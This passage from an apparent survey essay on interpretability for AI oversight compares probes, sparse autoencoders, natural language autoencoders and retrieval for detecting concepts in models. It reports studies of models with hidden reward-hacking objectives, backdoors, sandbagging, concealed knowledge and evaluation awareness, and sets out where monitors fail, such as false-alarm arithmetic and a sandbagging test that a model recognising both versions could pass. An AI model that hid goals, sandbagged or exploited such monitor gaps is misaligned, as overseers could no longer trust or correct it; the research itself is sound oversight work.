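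Most concepts are also rare in real traffic, so the team repeated the test with the concept in only about 1 per cent of texts. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of relevant texts that raise an alarm. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the probe's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68, while the labelled latent's fell from 0.77 to 0.28. If both detectors caught 70 per cent of the relevant texts, those scores would mean about two-thirds of the probe's alarms were correct, but fewer than a fifth of the latent's.

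The methods rank quite differently on steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors, but it steered worse than the latent with the unreliable label. Telling the model to include the concept worked better than any method that changed its activations. As in the deception experiments, the direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that controls it.

Labels were cheap in this experiment. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Wu and colleagues trained and released supervised dictionaries of about that size. But the price is this low only because a language model can write examples of these concepts on request. Realistic examples of an agent hiding sabotage are much harder to obtain.

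### When both sides get labels

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a second large comparison, in which Kantamneni and colleagues used the same labelled data for the autoencoder as for the other methods. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations and another on an autoencoder's latents. They also varied the amount of data, the balance between the two answers and the number of wrong labels. The latents did not add predictive power in any of these settings.

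Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened because an autoencoder loses information. It calculates its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain anything about the input that the activations lack. This limits what a classifier trained on latents could achieve with unlimited data. But with only a few examples, a classifier that chooses among meaningful latents might learn faster than one that weighs thousands of raw numbers. Kantamneni's team looked for an advantage when data were scarce and did not find one.

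In a harder test, also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, even though a probe can learn quirks of its examples that don't carry over, which might have given discovered concepts an advantage. The team found that the probes were very effective and took little compute. Partly because the autoencoders did worse, it deprioritised fundamental research on them.

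Such a gap could arise because the autoencoder missed a concept that the model uses, or because "harmful intent", like "deception", covers several different things inside the model. In the second case, the autoencoder could be describing the model accurately, with each latent responding to only part of what the term covers, but an overseer who has to block harmful prompts would still want the probe.

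Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from full decomposition, which Lindsey attributes to the needs of current safety work. Both decisions reflect pressure to produce tools that work on today's models, and they don't show that discovery has failed.

The evidence on steering has shifted somewhat since Wu and colleagues' experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents with the help of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated a latent as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They then scored each pairing of a latent and a tag by

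2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight c depends on π, the share of posts that have the tag, and on a chosen rate π₀:

c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, this makes c about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The formula scores each latent as if its topic occurred in one post in a thousand, which is closer to the conditions in which a safety monitor operates.

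With the new labels, steering with latents came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses little compute, but still trailed prompting. This supports the view that bad labels had made the latents look worse than they were. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairings that passed their filters. This shows that some latents steer some topics well, which is a weaker result than showing that there is a good latent for whatever topic an overseer chooses in advance. They also needed tagged posts to find those latents, so their method was no longer fully unsupervised.

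Overseers may have no labelled examples when a new concern first appears. Shone and Dunlap tested detectors for this situation, built from the model's own neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by the passages that activate them and by what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons usually did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but in most cases a classifier trained on labelled examples did better still. Someone still has to name the concept in advance, but the method doesn't require training a detector, so it could serve as a stopgap until there are enough examples to train a probe.

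### Looking for a problem nobody has named

Auditing tests are less common and harder to score. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

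This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access helped. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, and a team that finds a suspicious document in the data may not need any latents. Four teams and one model are also too small a sample to rank the methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed part of this difficulty. Their automated benchmark required agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This supports discovery more strongly than any detection test does, because the agents had to work out for themselves what the problem was.

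Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model to find the ones behind the new behaviour. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's apparently unrelated output. The investigators had deliberately built each problem into the model, but the comparison didn't require a detector for it. The neurons it identified helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Developers usually have the original model to compare with, but an outside inspector may not.

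The neurons also helped with models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An overseer who saw only the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

A general predefined concept can be of little use when the problem is specific and unknown. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had published for detecting such models, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger. However, this experiment only tested whether the directions could disable backdoors.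 The direction built from the six questions might still detect them, since Wu and colleagues' probes were also much better at detecting than at steering.

Retrieval is a newer alternative to autoencoders. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a language-model agent a searchable database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with the surrounding text stored next to each one. To interpret a new activation **a**, the agent finds similar activations in the database, reads their texts and guesses a shared theme. It averages the relevant activations to get a direction **u**, scaled to length one, and subtracts that theme from the original:

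**a**′ = **a** − (**a**·**u**)**u**

Searching again with **a**′ brings up activations that share some other theme, and the agent repeats the process until it has enough concepts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared retrieval with a published autoencoder and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each method had to list five main concepts from a passage's average activation. The passages came from Wikipedia and from summaries of bills in the United States Congress, and another language model judged the lists. Retrieval covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as the trained methods. The autoencoder's concepts were often vaguer, and duplicates made up 24 per cent of the oracle's concepts for bills and 31 per cent for Wikipedia.

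This comparison wasn't quite equal. The database contained few legal documents, and the agent did badly on bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. They didn't change the autoencoder's data, because that would have meant retraining it. Retrieval has the advantage that documents are easy to add, but an investigator must first realise which ones are missing. The autoencoder may also have done worse because it was trained on the activations of single tokens but was given averages over whole passages.

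Finding the subject of a passage is easier than finding a hidden objective, because the subject is in the text. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried to extract secrets from models fine-tuned to conceal them, which is more relevant to an audit. Retrieval did at least as well as the trained methods.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

To reconcile these mixed results, Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders do badly when the concept is an input to the task, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, but do well when the concept is the output. As examples of the second case, they cite one study of which concepts predict engagement with news headlines and another of which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Probes are poorly suited to finding such concepts because they can't produce a list of candidates.

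This argument fits nearly all the detection results. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering experiment is a partial exception, because latents they chose using labels steered known concepts almost as well as LoRA did. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make autoencoders more competitive.

The argument applies less well to the audits, because much of the success came from tools other than sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents read passages of text, Shone and Dunlap's auditor examined neurons, and retrieval beat an autoencoder at listing a passage's main concepts. These results support unsupervised discovery for unknown problems more strongly than they support sparse autoencoders.

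The headline study also depended on outcome data, which a monitor may lack. The researchers didn't know the relevant concepts in advance, but they knew how much engagement every headline had received, so they could pick out the few latents that predicted it. Investigators can do something similar after an incident by comparing the bad runs with the good ones. An overseer watching for a problem that has never occurred has no outcome to predict and no obvious way to choose among thousands of latents.

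### How much the two vocabularies overlap

The choice between predefined and discovered concepts would matter less if the two were usually the same. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) measured their overlap in image models. The predefined concepts came from concept bottleneck models, which score an image on human-defined concepts, such as wing colour in a photograph of a bird, and then use those scores to classify it.

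Both methods represent concepts as directions and normally combine them by adding positive amounts. The possible sums form a cone. Suppose an autoencoder has only two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cone contains the human concept (2, 1), which is the sum of the two, but not (0, 1), which would require subtracting the first direction from the second.

Rocchi and colleagues look for the point in the autoencoder's cone that best approximates each human concept, with a penalty for using many latents. Their coverage score is

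coverage = (sum of squared lengths of the approximations) / (sum of squared lengths of the human concepts)

Without the penalty, the best approximation to (0, 1) in the example is (0.5, 0.5). Its squared length is 0.5, so the coverage of that concept is 50 per cent.

The team also measured how well all the latents together predict the human concept scores (R²), whether the most active latents match the most active human concepts on the same image (F1), and how closely individual latents correlate with human concepts. For ResNet-50, a common image model, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones with random weights.

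| Measure | Birds, trained | Birds, untrained | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average correlation | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The untrained autoencoders have much higher coverage because random directions spread widely. For example, positive sums of three directions spaced evenly around a circle can reach every point in a plane, so those directions would cover any concept there perfectly without representing anything. Rocchi and colleagues therefore warn against using coverage on its own.

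The trained autoencoders do better on the other measures, but random weights achieved an R² of 0.85 on the bird images, so a high R² can mean little. Training made a much bigger difference on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. The latents together contained a good deal of information about the human concepts, but few individual latents matched one. Someone searching the latents for a familiar category might find none that matched it, even though a classifier could reconstruct the category from many of them.

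Overlap also depended on how many latents the autoencoder allowed to be active at once. Allowing more increased coverage, R² and F1, but made individual latents' directions less similar to human concepts. This work covers only image models, so its figures may not apply to language models or to concepts such as deception. Overlap is also an incomplete measure of success, because an autoencoder that matched the human list exactly would have discovered no new concepts.

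### What a fair test would need

None of these comparisons tests predefined and discovered vocabularies in the same audit on equal terms. Organisers could plant ten kinds of misconduct in separate copies of a model and tell two teams about five of them. One team would use those five to build probes, while the other could use them to choose latents or tune its search. The organisers would then score both teams on detecting the other five. These should differ from the first five in how they work, not just in wording, because a probe can pass an easy test by learning a template.

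The organisers should also include copies with nothing planted in them, because otherwise a team that always reports a problem would never raise a false alarm. Adding a third team that sees only the model's outputs would show whether reading activations helps. Giving investigators an untrained autoencoder would show how much they can achieve by reading plausible labels into noise.

Each team should have the same number of labelled examples, amount of computing and hours of expert time. The resources used to train an autoencoder are hard to allocate, because developers train it once and can then use its latents for many purposes. The organisers could report results both with and without counting those resources. If one team may make a correction after seeing poor results, such as adding legal documents to a database, the other teams should be allowed to make it too.

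Finally, the test should hold both teams to the same false-alarm rate, counted across all of a team's detectors. If each detector wrongly fires on one honest run in 10,000, three probes would together produce about three false alarms in 10,000 runs, while 16,384 latents would produce more than 16,000, or about 1.6 per run. A team that watches every latent would therefore need much stricter thresholds and would miss more real cases. The test would also need tens of thousands of honest runs to confirm a false-alarm rate that low.

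## Can people understand a vocabulary that comes from the model?

A discovered category is of little use to an overseer who cannot tell what it means. Discovered vocabularies contain far too many units for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Later work on labelling latents followed the method of a 2023 project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 labelled each neuron with a description based on the passages where the neuron was most active, then used that description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

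*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6 per cent. On average, a neuron was active on only 64 per cent of the test sentences that fit its label, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated it fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, a higher score did not mean a more accurate label (correlation −0.1).

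The scoring method explains much of this. Each score came from ten passages, five with very strong activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵), so the wrong label could nearly always get a perfect score.

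These error rates are out of date. In newer tests, a language model predicts from a unit's label whether the unit would be active on each text, or researchers steer the model under study with the unit and check whether the output matches the label. But Feldhus and Kopf warn that a good prediction score may reflect the skill of the predicting model rather than the quality of the label, and that labels change with the prompt and with the model that writes them. Bad labels were still common in 2025, when Wu and colleagues found that the latent whose label matched a concept was often not the best latent for that concept. The examples that activate a latent most strongly also don't reveal absorption, in which the latent fails to activate on cases it should cover.

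Words can also be too vague to test. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and a label such as "concealment" would require far more decisions of this kind.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no separate units to label. Its two language models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation **h** in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activation, **ĥ**. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

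FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

where **h̄** is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards text that leads to a better reconstruction. Because this reward doesn't depend on whether the text makes sense, the text became garbled in some early runs even as the FVE rose. The team therefore gives both halves of the NLA a warm start by training them on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each one describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a snippet of text. A penalty later discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style of these descriptions. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start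 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

In one investigation, free-text descriptions helped a team find mismatched training examples by expressing an idea that a designer would be unlikely to list in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

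The auditing benchmark was a harder test. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

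That is a large relative improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA mainly helped them connect habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have reproduced the documents' content from its own weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the text weaker evidence of what a particular activation contained.

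### Sound themes and invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA. Claims about the theme of the input text were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about particular people or things 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA might identify the subject correctly but name a source the passage never mentions.

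Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy for checking individual claims. The team therefore reads the descriptions for repeated themes and confirms important findings by other methods. All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, which readers can check against the transcript, unlike claims about what the model was planning.

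More training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and the writing got worse. In later work, Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are less likely to be false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*) instead changed the reconstruction target from a single activation to a distribution of possible ones, and report that this curbs the growth of invented claims.

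### Finding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training signal rewards identifying an activation rather than explaining it. Their example is a description of a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all that the reconstructor needs to find the right activation, so the part about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without changing the score.

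*how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this worry. It trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and gave one of them a warm start on deliberately false descriptions. That NLA finished with a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The false descriptions may have scored well partly because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start covered only the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. These were small NLAs with little training data, and Anthropic's make far more accurate claims, but the result shows that a good reconstruction score can accompany almost entirely false text.

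Steering is a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

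Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but reply that the state could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The link gives an overseer good evidence that a promised reward influenced the answer, but not that the model knowingly cheated. Šekrst and Geld also note that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, where overseers most need them. They worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

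The descriptions may also add little to what a careful reader could infer from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to evaluate such methods, a language model given only the original input did as well as one given the activations. Bazzani and Mossing designed tests to avoid this problem. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. It was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions contained information it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions may therefore help less when the overseer is a stronger model than the one it monitors.

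Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test did not improve with better NLAs or with training beyond an early stage. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which is often what an investigator wants to know.

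### Human categories return through the describing model

A verbaliser that writes free text can combine familiar words into a description that nobody prepared, so it can express concepts that a fixed list leaves out. But it is still limited by human language, because it learned its words from human writing and learned from Claude's summaries what a description of an activation should look like. If the model uses a concept with no short English equivalent, the verbaliser has to approximate it with words that already mean something else. An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, and some of that may be information that the model cannot put into words.

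The starting descriptions only partly determine what an NLA writes after training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But the NLA that started from false descriptions kept making false claims. Training seems to remove phrases that don't help reconstruction but keep a misleading way of describing things if the reconstructor can learn to read it.

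Researchers also return to predefined concepts when they want to measure something. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response, and a second language model judged whether any of them showed evaluation awareness. Defining this category took work, because a description of an exam question differs from a description of a model that thinks it is being examined. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that people can apply the category consistently to the descriptions, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate about the model.

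### Questions turned into programs

Overseers might prefer to ask direct questions, such as whether a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms). In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes the research organisation Transluce's plan to build an assistant that answers such questions. The assistant would translate each question into a short program that runs experiments on the model. To test for sandbagging, a program could generate 20 tasks of a given type and run the model on each with and without a notice that it is taking part in a safety evaluation. A judging model would rate the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. The program would report sandbagging if the average score was more than 1.5 points lower with the notice.

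Transluce would train the assistant on the results of a very large number of such programs, hiding some outputs and having it predict them from the others. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong", because running a program gives the correct answer. The assistant could then search for situations that meet a criterion, such as types of task on which this model sandbags. A person could check its answer by running the program on those tasks.

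This combines a fixed definition with an open search, and critics can dispute its specifics. They could argue that the 1.5-point threshold is too strict, or that the judging model mistakes short answers for unskilled ones. But the program tests only the definition written into it, so a model that recognised both versions of each task as a test could underperform equally on both and pass.

To trust the assistant, overseers would need evidence that its programs measure what people mean by their questions, and they would need to know how often it misses things. Running certain tasks can confirm a claim that a model sandbags on them, but no single run can confirm that it never sandbags. Auditing tests with planted problems could estimate the miss rate. Transluce's document is a plan that Transluce expects to change, so it doesn't include such results yet.

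### New words for machine concepts

All of these methods translate the model's concepts into words that people already use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words instead. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word for a machine concept will mislead. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers at OpenAI found in 2017. Its activity matched human ratings of sentiment reasonably well, but the name encourages people to assume that the neuron represents what they mean by sentiment. A name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them to look for differences. Sokal and Sneath had a similar motive when they called the things they classified "operational taxonomic units".

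To be useful, a new word must also be general enough that people have occasion to use it and specific enough to tell them something. Hewitt and colleagues show on a small scale that such words can work in prompts. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One of their words stands for a human concept of response length, and another for the model's own concept of a good response.

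One objection to new words is that a long description in ordinary words would do just as well. Hewitt and colleagues agree that such a description might be possible, but reply that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is a good argument for giving a concept a short name once people have grasped it, but it doesn't show that they can grasp it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and say the whole field depends on it.

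### Teaching grandmasters without words

Chess provides the best evidence so far that experts can learn a model's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people did not have.

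Researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected in a position with lines it had explored but not selected. They then looked for a direction in AlphaZero's activations that separated the selected line from the others at every step, using as few activation values as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept, and positions that fit it served as examples.

The team filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. It first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the later version in the example positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

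Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
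| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the team assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The study can't rule this out because all four players studied the concept puzzles, with no comparison group taught using other AlphaZero positions.

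The experiment also shows that people can partly learn a concept they cannot put into words. In one example, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers' best description of the concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would give a player little help in finding the move.

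### Why safety judgements are harder to teach

Filtering concepts for teachability made sense for chess lessons, because Schut and colleagues needed only a few good concepts and could discard most of the candidates. The same filter would be risky in a monitor, because overseers have no reason to expect a dangerous concept to be easy to teach.

Agreement with the model is also a better measure of success in chess than in monitoring. AlphaZero plays better chess than any person, so a grandmaster who learns to agree with it has probably learned something true about chess. But if a reviewer learns to agree with a language model about which actions are acceptable, the reviewer may have adopted its mistakes. Learning the model's concepts could still help the reviewer predict its actions, but the reviewer would need a separate standard to judge whether those actions are harmful.

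A company's reviewers would also face practical difficulties that the world chess champions did not. The champions had spent their lives studying chess positions and had long sessions on a handful of concepts, while reviewers would have less expertise and might face thousands of concepts. Reviewers would also get worse feedback, because AlphaZero can supply the answer to any chess puzzle, but people may disagree for months about whether an agent was concealing something.

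### A thousand small alarms

An overseer could decide to watch every discovered unit, whether or not anyone understands it. Suppose there are 1,000 alarms, and each is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. The chance that an input sets off at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so about 63 per cent of inputs would produce one. The average is one false alarm per input. A service with 100,000 inputs a day would get about 100,000 false alarms, and at two minutes each, checking them would occupy more than 400 people working eight-hour days.

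Real alarms would not be independent, because related units tend to be active together. False alarms would cluster on fewer inputs, but the total would still be 100,000. If the alarms were independent, keeping false alarms to about 0.1 per cent of inputs would require each alarm to be wrong on no more than one input in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to NLAs. The test for evaluation awareness flagged a response if any of 50 descriptions showed it, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per description, the test would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

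The labels affect how quickly a reviewer can dismiss an alarm. A reviewer can quickly see that "reads a test file" was harmless in a particular run, but has no obvious place to start with "latent 8,412". A misleading label may be worse, because the reviewer will look for the wrong thing. If only half of the text that activates a unit fits its label, as Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL, a reviewer who checks only for what the label describes would miss any problem in the other half.

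### Verdicts that nobody can dispute

Suppose a monitor stops the coding agent because latent 8,412 was unusually active, and the developer who owns the run objects that the agent did nothing wrong. If the alarm had been for "returning expected test outputs without computing them", reading the code would settle the dispute. With only the latent's number, people can confirm that the latent was active but can't decide whether the alarm was a mistake, because nobody has said what would count as one.

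A regulator could order developers to report every run in which latent 8,412 exceeds a certain value, and compliance would be easy to check. But without knowing what that latent represents, legislators could not debate whether the rule was too broad, and a developer accused of allowing something harmful could not argue that its case was different.

Both arguments require an agreed meaning, but not necessarily a definition. The grandmasters learned from examples, and reviewers might do the same. Before a monitor could use a discovered category to stop a run, its designers could show several reviewers examples of the category and ask each to classify new ones separately. If the reviewers' answers differed, the category would have no shared meaning yet. If their answers matched each other but not the unit's output, they would have learned a different category from the one the monitor detects.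 A reviewer could overrule the monitor in a particular case and explain the decision to someone else only if both kinds of agreement were high.

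## When is a concept in one model the same as a concept in another?

Suppose a probe for reward hacking flags 4 per cent of a coding agent's runs. The developer replaces the model but keeps the probe, and the rate falls to 2 per cent. The new model may cheat half as often, or the probe may miss more of the cheating. To find out which, the developer has to determine whether the probe's score still measures the same concept. The same problem arises when someone reuses an autoencoder's labels on a new model.

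Biologists face this problem when they compare parts of different organisms, and they have argued since before Darwin about what makes two parts the same.

### Owen's definition and Darwin's explanation

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous. The quadrate, a jaw bone in amphibians, is also homologous to the incus, a tiny bone in the mammalian ear, but matching bones by function would miss that pair.

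Darwin explained such matches by common ancestry, and biologists soon made ancestry part of the definition of homology. In *Homology and the Origin of Correspondence*, Brigandt (2001) separates this definition from the criteria biologists use to recognise homologues, such as position, connections to neighbouring parts and detailed structure. Anatomists had used similar criteria before they accepted evolution. Brigandt also finds a gap in the definition. To say that two parts derive from the same part of an ancestor, one must already know what makes a parent's part the same as its offspring's, and parts do not copy themselves from one generation to the next.

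A fine-tuned model starts from a copy of the base model's weights, so each of its neurons has one identifiable predecessor. But training may have changed the neuron's function, as evolution changed the quadrate from a jaw bone into a middle ear bone in mammals.

### Similarity, conjunction and congruence

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests for a proposed homology.

Concepts in two models would pass the test of similarity if the same inputs activated both, including inputs not used to find the match, and if steering with each had a similar effect on behaviour. Both conditions are necessary because two models might recognise the same situation but respond to it differently.

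In biology, the test of conjunction rejects a match between two body parts if both occur in one organism. An angel, for example, would show that wings are not modified arms, because it has both. A developer can run a comparable test by training a new probe on the successor model and using it alongside the old one. If the two probes flag the same runs, they may well measure the same concept. If each reliably detects runs that the other misses, the successor contains two concepts, and the new probe's concept does not match the old probe's.

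Conjunction is less decisive for units that an autoencoder finds, because it may have split one concept in two. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) found two latents for the word "United" in a single dictionary. Biologists make a similar exception for repeated parts such as vertebrae, which some treat as homologous within one animal.

A proposed homology passes the test of congruence if it agrees with the others. Hair, mammary glands and the three bones of the middle ear all identify the same group, the mammals. The proposal that birds and bats inherited their wings from a winged common ancestor conflicts with many other traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists use traits to infer groups and also use groups to reinterpret traits. Hennig called this "reciprocal illumination", while Sokal and Sneath thought it circular.

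For models, the nearest equivalent to a family tree is a single map from one model's internal representations to another's that works for many concepts. We can accept a proposed match if a map fitted to other material also works for this concept, so that a probe transferred through the map performs about as well as one trained directly on the new model.

In 1991 Mário de Pinna named the stages of this process. A match that a biologist proposes because of similarity is a primary homology, and it becomes a secondary homology if it passes the test of congruence. Olivier Rieppel and Maureen Kearney objected in 2002 that systematists were accepting primary homologies too easily and relying on congruence to expose the mistakes. They wanted biologists to test each proposed character against the anatomy. In *The Philosophy of Total Evidence and Its Relevance for Phylogenetic Inference*, Rieppel argues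 that congruence tests only whether statements cohere, so characters also need some grounding in causes.

Agnarsson and Coddington (2008), in *Quantitative tests of primary homology*, showed that such testing is practical. They compared ways of matching the hardened plates in male spiders' genitals, a task taxonomists had long found difficult. Matching by position relative to other parts gave a more coherent overall result than matching by special similarity or by function.

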